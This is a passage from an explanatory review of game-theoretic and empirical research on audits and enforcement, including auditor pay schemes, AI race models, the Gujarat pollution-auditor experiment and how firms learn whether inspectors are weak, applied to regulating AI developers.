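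In their worked example, the probability of harm is 0.6 if the vendor does nothing. When switching is hard and there are no independent audits, the vendor reduces it only to 0.37. Easier switching lowers it to 0.27. Adding strong independent audits, with an exposure of 1, eliminates the harm, though an exposure of about 0.42 would be enough however hard it is to switch. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has fitted the model to real vendors.

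Independent audits partly replace the customer's monitoring, since a safer system leaves less for the customer to find. When switching is easy, the paper's equations imply that an audit exposure of 0.2 cuts monitoring roughly in half. The vendor's reduction in harm rises by about 0.135, from 0.33 to 0.46, but would have risen by 0.2 if monitoring had stayed the same. Burnat and Davidson prove that this loss of monitoring can weaken the effect of stronger audits but never reverse it.

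The model leaves out most of what could make audits backfire. The vendor pays separately for documentation and for reducing harm, so one does not take staff from the other. The vendor can't pay to hide evidence, and the minimum level of auditability stops it from becoming more opaque. The penalty depends on harm rather than on a particular practice, so audits cannot enforce the wrong practice. The proof therefore shows that stronger audits help under these conditions, but AI developers may not meet all of them.

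Even in this model, auditing can be too strong for a given penalty. If reducing harm cost twice as much as in the example, society would do best if the vendor cut the probability of harm by 0.5 and left the remaining 0.1. Cutting it further would cost more than the harm it prevented. With an audit exposure of 1, however, the vendor would cut it by about 0.59. The regulator could prevent this excess by lowering the penalty as its audits improved. Very high expected penalties could also make the vendor give up the sale.

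### Firms that learn where the limit is

The models above assume that companies know which choice is best for them. In Xufeng He's (2026) simulation, *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules*, companies learn this by trial and error. Eighty companies compete in a market for 240 periods. Each chooses among seven strategies, ranging from doing more than the rule requires to openly breaking it, and sometimes copies a more profitable competitor. The regulator limits how risky a company's conduct may be. The simulation compares five kinds of regulation, with 30 runs of each.

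Replacing a vague rule with a precise, machine-readable one made firms' conduct worse. The share of firms just inside the limit rose from about 37% to 41%, the share in violation from 22% to 27%, and an index of harm to consumers from 0.175 to 0.202. Firms could find the limit more easily, adjust to it faster and copy competitors operating close to it.

More accurate measurement accounted for little of this. In a smaller set of runs, the harm index was 0.201 with the full change and 0.179 when only the regulator's measurements became more precise. Copying between firms mattered more, since the index fell to 0.192 when a machine-readable rule did not make copying more common. Faster adjustment did not add to the harm, since the index was 0.203 without it. A regulator could therefore detect violations more accurately without necessarily encouraging this behaviour, provided it did not also make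 its methods easy to learn.

Additional audits achieved little by themselves. In one set of runs, the regulator audited firms with a probability of 0.16 and took no special measures against gaming, and the harm index was 0.196. When the regulator audited with a probability of only 0.12, but added some randomness to its audits and a review whenever there were signs of harm, the index was 0.177. Most of the improvement came from the reviews. Removing them raised the index to 0.197, while removing the randomness raised it only to 0.179. According to the paper, these measures work best when harmful conduct is visible enough to trigger a review. This seriously limits their use against AI risks that rarely cause harm but could be catastrophic when they do.

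A regulator that changed its rules in response to harm reduced the index only slightly, from 0.202 to 0.194, and about as many firms stayed close to the limit. A regulator that learned by trial and error reduced violations more than any other, but it changed its rules far more often, which would make them hard for real companies to follow.

In the simulation, a regulator could increase its audits by a third and gain almost nothing if firms had already learned to operate around the limit. None of the reported results shows more auditing causing more harm. The simulated firms are not AI developers, and their costs and the harm they do are invented.

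### Weak standards and weak audits

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) finds that regulation can reduce safety, but this is not evidence that weak audits backfire. The paper varies the safety standard and which companies it covers, and assumes that the regulator enforces it. No one in the model can violate the standard, and the model does not include the chance of detection.

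In the model, a general-purpose developer builds an AI system and makes it safe to some degree. A specialist adapts the system for a particular use and can make it safer. Safety brings in revenue, which the two companies share, and each pays for its own work. They bargain over the shares before either invests. The regulator can set a minimum level of safety for one or both companies.

In the main worked example, the final product's safety is 0.50 without regulation and falls to 0.49 when the specialist alone must meet a minimum of 0.49. Without the rule, the general-purpose developer invests in safety because a less safe product would earn less. The rule requires the specialist to reach 0.49 in any case, so the general-purpose developer can leave more of the safety work to the specialist. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak standard for the specialist will reduce safety in this way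 whenever the companies share revenue and costs rise with the square of the investment.

Safety can fall much further than in that example. If the two companies split revenue equally, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety under the paper's equations. At a minimum of 0.38, the general-purpose developer invests nothing, the specialist does just enough to comply, and safety drops from 0.50 to 0.38. A minimum below 0.375 has no effect, and one above 0.5 improves safety.

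Regulating both companies can avoid the problem. With a minimum of 0.5 for the general-purpose developer and 1 for the specialist, safety doubles to 1 and each company's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. Without the rule, both companies would have liked to invest more, but neither could trust the other to do so. The standard commits both to investing more, provided that someone enforces it.

Regulation has more favourable effects in a newer model from *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026). In it, one provider supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it for a customer-service chatbot. The provider and the firms can both pay for additional safety training. A minimum safety standard, applied to either the provider or the firms, raises their combined investment or leaves it unchanged. However, if the standard is too strict, firms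 may decide not to use the language model, or the provider may leave the market.

Tsoy says the result differs from Laufer and colleagues' because they simplified costs and did not model competition and bargaining directly. The timing of bargaining probably matters a great deal. In the earlier model, the companies fix their shares before anyone invests, so the general-purpose developer earns nothing extra for saving the specialist money. In Tsoy's model, the provider invests first and then negotiates its fees. A stricter standard makes the provider's safety work more valuable to the firms, and the provider can charge them for it.

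This model doesn't test weak auditing either, because Tsoy assumes that well-designed audits and sufficiently large fines enforce the rules perfectly. The model also assumes that audit costs don't depend on how much companies invest, and it covers only everyday errors, such as toxic language or bad legal advice, not catastrophic risks.

Audit strength could still matter in both models if an auditor can prove only large departures from a standard. Suppose the official minimum for a specialist is 0.6, but the auditor cannot prove a shortfall of less than 0.2, so the specialist has to reach only 0.4. In Laufer and colleagues' model with an equal split, this would reduce safety from 0.50 to 0.40. An auditor who could prove any shortfall above 0.05 would raise safety to 0.55, and one who could prove only shortfalls above 0.3 would have no effect. In Tsoy's model, the weaker auditors would at worst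 have no effect. Neither paper makes this calculation, but it suggests that whether weak audits backfire could depend on how AI companies pay each other for safety work.

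## What gives auditors a reason to look hard

An auditor largely determines how accurately it detects violations by choosing whom to hire and how long they spend with a developer. Spotting a shortened risk test may take engineers who could earn far more working for the developer, and they may need weeks with its systems. An auditor could save most of that money by sending two junior staff to read the developer's reports instead. Both kinds of audit can end in a certificate, and because violations usually stay hidden, it may be years before anyone discovers that the cheaper audit's certificate was less reliable. The inspection game treats the value of finding a violation as fixed, but for a private auditor it depends on how the auditor is paid.

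In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) model a government that requires AI companies to use private auditors but cannot tell good auditors from poor ones. They find that paying auditors for each violation they catch, the most obvious approach, gives them no lasting reason to improve. The version published in 2024 uses the same model.

### Why companies race

The model builds on one from Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), *To regulate or not*, in which two companies compete to be first with a valuable AI capability. A company that takes safety precautions needs W rounds of work. One that skips them works s times as fast, but it may suffer a disaster that wipes out its winnings. It avoids disaster with probability p. Two companies working at the same speed are equally likely to win.

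Han and colleagues measure success by average winnings per round, so winning a prize sooner counts for more. When the prize is large, the cost of precautions and any income along the way hardly matter. In units of the prize divided by W, a company then receives roughly the following.

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Company is safe | 1/2 | 0 |
| Company is unsafe | ps | ps/2 |

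Two safe companies receive 1/2 each and two unsafe ones ps/2 each, so the companies as a group do better by developing safely when ps is below 1, or p < 1/s. But each company decides for itself. One that thinks its rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe will compare the totals of the two rows. It chooses safety only if 1/2 is more than ps + ps/2, which means p < 1/(3s). Game theorists call the choice that wins this comparison risk-dominant. In Han and colleagues' simulations, where companies copy more successful ones, it is the choice that tends to spread. There is therefore a range,

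1/(3s) < p < 1/s,

in which the group would do better with safe development but the companies race anyway. Han and colleagues call it the dilemma zone.

If skipping precautions makes a company 1.5 times as fast, the zone runs from p = 0.22 to p = 0.67, or from a 78% risk of disaster down to 33%. At a risk of 60%, a company with a safe rival can raise its payoff from 0.5 to ps = 0.6 by racing. If both companies race, each receives 0.3 instead of the 0.5 it would receive if both were safe.

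Both versions of *Both Eyes Open* print the two inequalities in the wrong direction, as p > 1/(3s) and p > 1/s. The payoffs support the direction given here, and *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) confirms it by placing the risk of disaster between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s).

The upper limit of the zone, 1/s, is based only on the companies' own gains and losses. As an illustration, Bova and colleagues consider language models with a 50% risk of disaster and a fourfold gain in speed. Then ps is 2, so racing comes out ahead in the model and an audit that slows the companies down counts as overregulation. Few people outside the companies would accept that risk for the sake of speed. When Bova and colleagues add harm to the public equal to 20% of the benefit of having the new capability early, auditing becomes worthwhile in many more cases.

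Han and colleagues find that with more than two companies the zone extends to higher risks, because a single reckless company is enough to win the race. They also find that in races so long that income along the way matters more than the prize, the chance of detection matters more than speed. In part of that range, the companies are more cautious than is good for them as a group, so less monitoring would leave them better off. This result also ignores harm to others unless the companies bear it.

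### How accurate an auditor has to be

Suppose an auditor examines every company and catches an unsafe one with probability d, and that a company has to stop work if caught. An unsafe company with a safe rival now receives ps only if it escapes detection, and a safe company with an unsafe rival wins whenever the auditor catches the rival. Two unsafe companies share the prize unless the auditor catches both. Safety is risk-dominant when

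1/2 + d > ps(1 − d) + ps(1 − d²)/2.

If the risk of disaster is 40% and s is 1.5, ps is 0.9, so the auditor needs an accuracy of about 0.41.

Bova and colleagues doubt that a government could force a powerful company to stop. They point out that Microsoft still operates in the markets where it once faced legal action for anti-competitive behaviour. In their main results, a company caught being unsafe continues at half the speed of a safe one, which leaves it a one-in-three chance of beating a safe rival. The table gives the accuracy needed under each assumption when s is 1.5.

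| Risk of disaster | Company must stop if caught | Company continues at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| 60% | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| 40% | 0.41 | 0.61 |

These figures come from the published payoffs, corrected to include the factor s in what an unsafe company receives against a safe rival. The original race model includes s there, but the paper leaves it out. A footnote in the paper assumes that two unsafe companies must both stop if the auditor catches both. Applying that assumption would lower the last figure to 0.57.

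A milder sanction requires a more accurate auditor, just as a smaller S raises the deterrence threshold. The auditor also has to be more accurate when the risk of disaster is lower, because a company that thinks it can probably race without causing a disaster is less afraid to try.

### Why a bounty stops working

Bova and colleagues assume that a good auditor has an accuracy of 0.6 and loses 1 per company, while a poor auditor finds nothing and breaks even. Companies can see how good their auditor is before they decide whether to take precautions. This is plausible, since a company meets the auditor's staff and hears their questions, while the government sees only a certificate.

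The government could pay auditors a bounty for each unsafe company they catch, which Bova and colleagues call an adversarial incentive. Or it could pay every auditor a fee and take it back if the auditor misses an unsafe company, which they call a vigilant incentive. A flat payment to every auditor would not help, because an ineffective auditor would collect it too. The table shows what an auditor earns per company, after costs, if the bounty or the fee is 1.2.

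| What companies do | Bounty, good auditor | Bounty, poor auditor | Fee, good auditor | Fee, poor auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always violate | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Comply only if the auditor is good | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always comply | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

No bounty, however large, rewards an auditor for being accurate when companies know in advance that the auditor is good. Those companies take precautions, so the auditor finds no violations to collect the bounty on and loses the 1 it spent on accuracy. If companies always violated, any bounty above about 1.67 would cover the extra cost of a good auditor.

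A larger bounty can even favour poor auditors. If a poor auditor caught 10% of violations, its clients would probably still break the rules, and a bounty of 20 would earn it an average of 2 per company. The good auditor would still lose 1, because its clients all comply.

The problem is milder in the inspection game, where developers cannot predict audits and some keep violating the rules, so the regulator still has violations to find. In Bova and colleagues' model, companies adjust to the particular auditor they face. They simulate 50 auditors and 50 companies that copy their more successful peers. Under the bounty, auditors learn not to invest in accuracy, and companies in the dilemma zone keep racing.

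A government could unintentionally give auditors much the same incentive as a bounty if its official ratings gave the highest marks to those that had exposed the most violations, and good marks brought in more work. Bova and colleagues add that auditors paid per violation have a reason to exaggerate what they find, especially when real violations are scarce.

The argument does not apply to the bug bounties that many technology companies offer to outsiders who find security flaws. The company pays these bounties itself and usually faces no punishment for what is found, so it has no reason to hide the flaw. But Bova and colleagues expect the problem to return if a regulator begins to punish companies based on bug-bounty reports.

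### Paying unless the auditor missed a violation

The returnable fee works better because a good auditor keeps it when its clients behave. A poor auditor's clients take risks, so it loses the fee. If good auditing costs k more than poor auditing and a poor auditor catches an unsafe company with probability q, the fee F makes good auditing worthwhile when

F > k/(1 − q²).

The square is presumably there because the auditor covers both companies in a race and keeps its fee only if it catches both. With k = 1, the fee must exceed 1 if a poor auditor catches no violations and 1.33 if it catches half of them.

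In the simulations, many auditors in the dilemma zone become good ones under this scheme. Some do not, because if companies get used to complying with every auditor, a poor auditor keeps the whole fee and saves the cost of accuracy (last row of the table). Auditors then become less accurate, and some companies start violating again.

The fee also fails to motivate auditors when companies would commit violations regardless of what the auditor does, because even a good auditor then misses too many violations to earn back its costs. Bova and colleagues regard this as a useful failsafe. In their comparison, a government regulator with a fixed accuracy of 0.6 stops all racing in the dilemma zone but also slows companies down where the risks are low, whereas private auditors give up in those low-risk cases. However, a large gain in speed affects a company's choice in the same way as a low risk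 of disaster, so auditors would also give up on the companies with the most to gain from haste. This makes the failsafe a poor one if a disaster would also harm the public.

Bova and colleagues warn against combining a fee with a bounty. When they turned 20% of the fee into a bounty, the scheme's benefit disappeared, while a 10% bounty did little damage. This may be because, with total pay of 1.2, a 20% bounty leaves a fee of 0.96, which doesn't cover the extra cost of 1, while a 10% bounty leaves 1.08, which does. A government willing to spend more could perhaps afford both.

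The scheme also works less well with ten AI companies than with 50, because a small group behaves more erratically. Cutting the number of auditors to ten makes no difference in the model. The result for ten companies is probably more relevant, since only a handful of companies train the most advanced AI models.

### Who finds the missed violations

A government can take back a fee only if it learns that the auditor missed something. In the model, the government always finds out, and Bova and colleagues accept that this requires it to be able to monitor AI companies independently. That is a demanding assumption for a government that needed auditors because it had trouble seeing violations.

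Suppose the government discovers only a share m of the misses. A poor auditor that catches nothing then keeps its fee with probability 1 − m, and good auditing pays only when

F × m > k.

The fee has to be more than twice the extra cost of good auditing if the government discovers half the misses, and more than ten times that cost if it discovers a tenth. If the government discovered misses only when a model caused harm, and one model in a hundred did, the fee would have to be at least a hundred times the cost. The government would owe that fee for every company in every period, even if they all complied.

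A penalty on top of the lost fee would be cheaper for the government. With m at 0.1 and a fee of 1.2, a penalty of just over 8.8 for each discovered miss would make good auditing pay. In the simulations, a high enough penalty drives out poor auditors except where risks are very low. But an auditor with few assets may be unable to pay, and a good auditor with an accuracy of 0.6 would still miss four in ten of any violations its clients committed. Bova and colleagues warn that if good auditors faced large fines for honest mistakes, nobody might want the job. They suggest sparing auditors that can show they did everything they could and did not overstate their confidence.

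### Users who care who enforces the rules

The public might reward good enforcement even if the government cannot. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models users who decide whether to adopt an AI system, developers who decide whether to follow the rules, and regulators who decide whether to enforce them. The regulators may be private audit firms, and they receive funding f whenever a user adopts a system. Enforcing the rules costs them c, and punishing a violator costs a further h.

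Let x be the share of users who adopt and y the share of developers who comply. In the basic version, choosing to enforce changes a regulator's payoff by

−c − x(1 − y)h.

This is always negative, so regulators don't enforce and developers don't comply, however severe the punishment. If unsafe systems harm their users, people also stop adopting AI.

A reward r for each violator caught can change the regulator's decision. Enforcement then pays when

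x(1 − y)(r − h) > c.

In one set of simulations, c is 0.5 and r − h is 1.5. If every user adopts, regulators gain from enforcing only while more than a third of developers violate the rules. Once violations fall below that level, regulators stop enforcing, violations rise again, and regulators resume enforcing to earn the reward. In some simulations this cycle never ends. The reward is a bounty, and it has the weakness that Bova and colleagues describe.

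In the third version, users adopt a system only if its regulator has a good reputation, so a regulator that neglects enforcement loses its funding. Here x is the share of users willing to adopt on those terms, and enforcement pays when

xf + x(1 − y)(r − h) > c.

If every developer complies, the second term is zero but the first remains. With f at 4 and c at 0.5, enforcement still pays as long as more than one user in eight is willing to adopt. If c is 5, the funding can't cover the cost of enforcement even when every user is willing, and compliance breaks down. Alalawi and colleagues conclude that enforcement has to be affordable and that governments should help users tell reliable regulators from unreliable ones.

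Conditional trust shares an advantage with the returnable fee: the regulator's income depends on doing the job well and continues when violations stop. But conditional trust also depends on someone knowing which regulators do the job well. The model assumes that every regulator's reputation is public before users choose, and that a regulator that enforces the rules catches every violator. Users may be able to judge regulators of products they use every day. They have much less influence over a risk test that a developer should have run before its own staff used an AI model, because no outside customer is deciding whether to adopt it.

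### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

A government can also find missed violations by rechecking a random sample of audits. If it rechecked one audit in five and always recognised a missed violation, the returnable fee would have to be more than five times the extra cost of good auditing. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested rechecks at this rate as part of a broader reform in Gujarat, India (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

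Since 1996, Gujarat had required many heavily polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of factory in the study, cost around 40,000. The low price suggests that some auditors did not take all the readings they reported.

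The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly selected 233 of them to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 continued as before. Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Independent engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

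Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of factories still under the old rules, so that Duflo and colleagues could compare the two groups of auditors.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to colleges | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

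"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. Under the old rules, auditors reported only 7% of particulate readings as above the limit, but the colleges found that 59% were. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported higher pollution under the new ones, so the change was not simply due to better auditors moving to the reformed system.

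Factories under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other factories, excluding those in a parallel experiment with more frequent inspections. Most of the difference was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was not statistically significant. A few extremely dirty factories under the old rules also contributed to the difference. Capping the highest readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, though Duflo and colleagues argue that those readings were probably genuine.

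Yet the share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The dirtiest factories, which the regulator punished most severely, made most of the reductions. Better auditing therefore made the worst violations smaller without clearly making violations less common. The regulator's willingness to act probably mattered. In the year before the study, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about one factory in ten.

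The experiment tested the reform as a package, so it cannot show how much each part contributed. Reported pollution at factories under the new rules jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had its own effect. However, all the auditors under those rules became eligible for it at the same time. There is also tentative evidence that auditors became more accurate at factories under the old rules after a college rechecked one of their audits. Random assignment probably mattered too, because factories that could choose their auditors could have looked for lenient ones.

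Unlike a bounty, accuracy pay rewards an auditor for measuring a clean factory correctly, so it continues to work when violations become rare. The rechecks also found missed violations without waiting for someone to be harmed. Both depended on a second measurement that was easy to make. A college could return to the same chimney ten days later with the same kind of equipment, but a second auditor of last year's risk test would have only the same logs and engineers to consult. The auditors in Gujarat also knew how to measure pollution and mainly lacked a reason to report it truthfully. An honest auditor of an AI developer may miss a violation because nobody has a good way to find it, and a recheck using the same methods would probably miss it too.

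## How developers learn whether the auditor is weak

Developers act on their own estimate of the probability that a violation will be detected. An auditor that hires better engineers therefore deters no additional developers until they notice the change, and an auditor that has lost half its staff may keep deterring them for years. Developers usually can't look the probability up, so they infer it from how often they and their competitors are audited and from what the auditors find.

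### Missed audits, clean audits and findings

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer doesn't know whether its auditor is weak or strong, but initially thinks there is a 30% chance that it is weak. A weak auditor audits the developer in 10% of years and a strong one in 60%, and an audit by either finds a violation with probability 0.8. The developer therefore expects an audit with probability 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.45, and detection with probability 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.36. This is above the deterrence threshold of 0.25 used earlier, so the developer complies.

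Then a year passes without an audit. This happens 90% of the time with a weak auditor and 40% of the time with a strong one, so by Bayes' rule the chance that the auditor is weak rises to

(0.3 × 0.9)/(0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.49.

After one year without an audit, expected detection falls to about 0.28, and the developer still complies. After a second year without one, the chance that the auditor is weak is 68%, expected detection is about 0.21, and the developer shortens its test. This may be a mistake, because a strong auditor goes two years in a row without auditing 16% of the time.

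In this simple case, the developer compares one year's gain with one year's expected sanction and ignores how being caught would affect its later profits.

An audit moves the developer's estimate the other way and also gives the auditor evidence about the developer. The next table shows what can be learned from each first-year outcome if the auditor initially thinks that half of developers always comply and half always violate.

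| Outcome of the first year | Chance the auditor is weak | Expected detection | Chance the developer always complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the year begins | 30% | 0.36 | 50% |
| No audit | 49% | 0.28 | 50% |
| Clean audit | 7% | 0.45 | 83% |
| Finding | 7% | 0.45 | 0% |

A missed audit is evidence only about the auditor, since nobody has checked the developer. A clean audit shows that the auditor can carry out audits and is evidence that the developer complies, though an audit would miss one violation in five. A finding shows that the developer violated the requirements, provided there are no false alarms. Once one audit has been carried out, whether or not it finds a violation, it would take four missed audits in a row for the expected probability of detection to fall below 0.25.

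Customers and investors often know only whether a regulator has ever found a violation. Fluet and Mungan point out that a clean record means less when regulators seldom detect offenders. If half of developers violate and the detection probability is 0.4, about 38% of those with a clean record are violators. At 0.1, the figure is 47%, so a developer loses less reputation when it is caught. Weak detection therefore reduces both the chance of being caught and the reputational penalty, and the fine has to rise more than proportionally to compensate.

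### The capacity trap

*Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (Lukyanov, 2026) analyses this kind of learning when both sides also care about the future. A firm is either committed and always complies, or strategic and violates when it benefits from doing so. An inspector is either constrained or functioning. A constrained inspector audits at a fixed low rate. A functioning inspector chooses between low and high effort, and high effort makes an audit more likely but not certain. Each side knows its own type but not the other's, and the types never change.

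In each period, both sides observe one of three signals: no audit, a clean audit or a detected violation. Audits miss some violations but never produce false alarms, and a detected violation ends the relationship.

The central theorem is that after enough missed audits in a row, every strategic firm violates even though every functioning inspector is trying its hardest to audit. Lukyanov calls this a capacity trap. The result holds in every sequential equilibrium of the game, which roughly means whenever both sides choose their best actions given beliefs that fit what they have seen, if the payoffs meet certain conditions and the inspector is not already too confident that the firm is committed.

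By assumption, a functioning inspector audits more often than a constrained one, even at low effort. Each missed audit therefore makes the firm think a constrained inspector is more likely, whatever effort a functioning one would have made. Eventually the firm expects so few audits that violating pays even if a functioning inspector would make the maximum effort. The inspector has learned nothing new about the firm from the missed audits. A functioning inspector therefore still thinks it probably faces a strategic firm, and it can infer that such a firm now violates. This makes an audit well worthwhile, so the inspector makes the maximum effort. After another missed audit, the firm becomes more confident that the inspector is constrained, and both sides keep doing the same thing.

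In the inspection game, a regulator audits less when it expects compliance. An inspector in a capacity trap, by contrast, expects violations and audits as often as it can, but the firm cannot see this effort and doubts the inspector's ability. A bounty or a returnable fee would not help, because the inspector cannot try harder.

In one of Lukyanov's numerical examples, a constrained inspector audits 2% of the time and a functioning one 20% or 80%, depending on effort. Audits are 90% accurate. The firm initially thinks the two types of inspector are equally likely, and it values a payoff in the next period half as much as one now. Seven missed audits in a row are enough to guarantee the trap. By that point, the firm thinks the inspector is at least 81% likely to be constrained, and it expects an audit at most 17% of the time. One more missed audit brings the expected chance of an audit below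 6%. The chance of starting with a run of seven missed audits is at least 43%, because a constrained inspector is very likely to produce one.

Patient firms are harder to trap because a violator that is caught also loses everything it could have earned later. The more a firm values those future earnings, the surer it needs to be that the inspector is weak before it violates. In a similar example, Lukyanov's guarantee requires 575 missed audits if the firm values the next period at 90% of the current one, and 9,892 if it values it at 99%. With one possible audit per quarter, 575 missed audits would take almost 144 years. Lukyanov stresses that these are upper limits on the run length needed, not predictions of when the trap begins. It could begin much sooner, but the theorem does not prove that it does.

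The theorem also applies only after an unbroken run of missed audits from a suitable starting point, and most relationships may never have such a run. A clean audit can end the guarantee because it can raise both the firm's confidence that the inspector is capable and the inspector's confidence that the firm is honest. In a separate two-period example, the chance of an undetected violation in the second period is 83% after a missed audit and 12% after a clean one. Further missed audits can reverse the rise in the firm's confidence. The inspector's confidence falls only if the inspector detects a violation, because a missed audit leaves it unchanged and a clean one can only raise it.

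The model assumes that a finding ends the relationship, which fits AI regulation badly. A fined AI developer would normally stay in business and face the same regulator the next year. It would therefore have less to lose from a finding, which makes violations more attractive. But it would also know that the regulator could detect violations, which would probably bring it out of the trap.

In the model, both sides also know how accurate audits are, but accuracy may be what developers are least sure of. Suppose a developer thinks an auditor's accuracy is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.2. It shortens a required test, and the auditor examines the test but misses the violation. The developer should now put the chance that accuracy is 0.2 at 80%, up from 50%, and its expected accuracy falls from 0.5 to 0.32. If it faces an audit 70% of the time, its expected chance of being caught falls from 35%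 to 22%. A violator therefore learns from a clean audit that the auditor is more likely to be weak, while a developer that had complied would learn nothing about accuracy from the same result. Lukyanov cites related work by Cheynel, Cianciaruso and Zhou, in which fraud escalates as the culprits lose respect for a monitor that keeps failing to detect it.

Raising the weakest auditor's capacity makes developers slower to lose confidence in the auditor. Lukyanov finds that, among inspection systems with the same average audit rate at full effort, expected auditing falls less after each run of missed audits when the weak and strong inspectors are more alike. In the opening example, suppose the government shared staff between agencies so that a weak auditor reached 30% of developers a year and a strong one about 51%. The expected audit rate would still be 45%, but it would take ten missed audits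 in a row, instead of two, to push expected detection below 0.25. However, bringing a weak agency up to standard may cost more than a strong one saves by doing less.

### Auditing past violators more often

A developer can also learn that its own conduct will change how often it faces an audit. Harrington (1988), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, used this idea to explain a puzzle in American pollution control. According to *Regulatory dealing*, a later paper, firms complied much of the time even though the Environmental Protection Agency rarely pursued the violations it saw and the penalties were small compared with the cost of compliance.

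In Harrington's model, the regulator divides firms into a lenient group, with few inspections and small fines, and a strict group, with more inspections and larger fines. A firm moves to the strict group when an inspector catches it violating in the lenient one. If an inspector later finds the firm complying, it has some chance of returning to the lenient group. A firm that complies in the strict group avoids a fine and may return to a long period of light inspection.

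Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, give a numerical version. Complying costs 200 per period. The lenient group has a 20% chance of inspection and a fine of 50, and the strict group has a 50% chance and a fine of 300. A firm that passes an inspection in the strict group has a 90% chance of returning to the lenient one. Even in the strict group, the expected fine for violating is 150, which is less than the cost of complying, so a firm that considered only the current period would always violate. Their formulas give the following total costs, with each period counting 90% as much as the one before.

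| Policy | Starting in the lenient group | Starting in the strict group |
|---|---|---|
| Always comply | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Comply only in the strict group | 599 | 877 |
| Never comply | 1,000 | 1,500 |

The firm does best by violating in the lenient group and complying in the strict one until it returns to the lenient group, so it complies in about 31% of periods. If the chance of returning were 25% instead of 90%, it would spend longer in the strict group, comply in about 62% of periods, and be inspected in 38% of them. If the regulator instead inspected every firm 38% of the time with a fine of 300, the average fine would be only 115 and no firm would comply. But if the chance of returning were below about 22%, the firm would give up on returning and never comply.

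Oddly, the firms that violate under this scheme are the ones with good records. A regulator might accept this when firms slightly exceed the limit on a common pollutant. It would be much less acceptable for AI risk tests, where a single missed flaw could matter more than years of good conduct.

Cason and Gangadharan tested these incentives on 114 students. When the chance of returning from the strict group to the lenient group was 90%, participants violated 89% of the time in the lenient group and 37% in the strict group, compared with the 100% and zero that the theory predicts. Lowering the chance to 10% raised violations in the strict group to 49%, compared with a predicted 100%. The prospect of lighter inspection therefore reduced violations, but by much less than the model predicts. Participants also knew every probability in advance, unlike real developers.

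Raymond (1999) argues that Harrington's results in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* depend heavily on assuming that all firms are identical and that the regulator knows their compliance costs. The results do not always hold when costs differ and only the firms know them. An AI regulator would have the same difficulty, because a chance of returning to less frequent audits that motivates one developer might lead another to give up.

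Audit accuracy also matters. In the example, an inspector always recognises a violation. If accuracy were 0.5 and nothing else changed, a violator in the strict group would often pass its inspections and return to the lenient group. Starting from the strict group, a developer would then face a cost of about 389 if it never complied, compared with 673 if it complied whenever it was in that group, so it would violate in both groups. A regulator that recognises few violations therefore has trouble identifying which developers to watch and gives them less reason to reform.

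False alarms cause the opposite problem. Cason and Gangadharan describe a scheme by Greenberg that puts habitual offenders in a third group, which no firm can leave. The scheme can greatly reduce violations when inspectors make no mistakes. But if inspectors sometimes accuse compliant firms, every firm eventually enters the third group, and the regulator has to inspect all of them in every period.

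*Regulatory dealing* suggests that firms may also comply in some areas because the agency tolerates their violations in others. A regulator could similarly overlook an AI developer's late paperwork as long as the developer ran its risk tests in full. An outsider who saw the late paperwork go unpunished might wrongly conclude that the regulator was weak.

### Deterrence after a public finding

When a regulator catches one company, the others learn that it has been inspecting. Dilmé and Garrett, in *Residual Deterrence* (working paper 2017, journal article 2019), explain why this can keep offending low for some time afterwards. In their model, a regulator faces a new firm in each period, and firms see only past convictions. The regulator gains from convictions, pays for each inspection, and pays extra whenever it resumes inspecting after a pause, since it may have to hire specialists or study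 an unfamiliar industry.

A conviction proves that the regulator was inspecting in the previous period. Fewer firms then offend, because they expect the regulator to keep inspecting rather than stop and have to pay the start-up cost again later. Without another conviction, firms become less sure that the regulator is still inspecting, and offending gradually returns to its usual level, where it stays until the next conviction. If there is no start-up cost, a past conviction has no effect on offending in this model.

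Higher start-up costs lengthen the quiet period after a conviction, but they also raise the usual level of offending, because the regulator needs a better chance of a conviction before it will start investigating. Dilmé and Garrett find that when inspections can be frequent, lower start-up costs reduce long-run average offending. A long quiet period after a fine may therefore be a sign that the regulator is slow to start new investigations.

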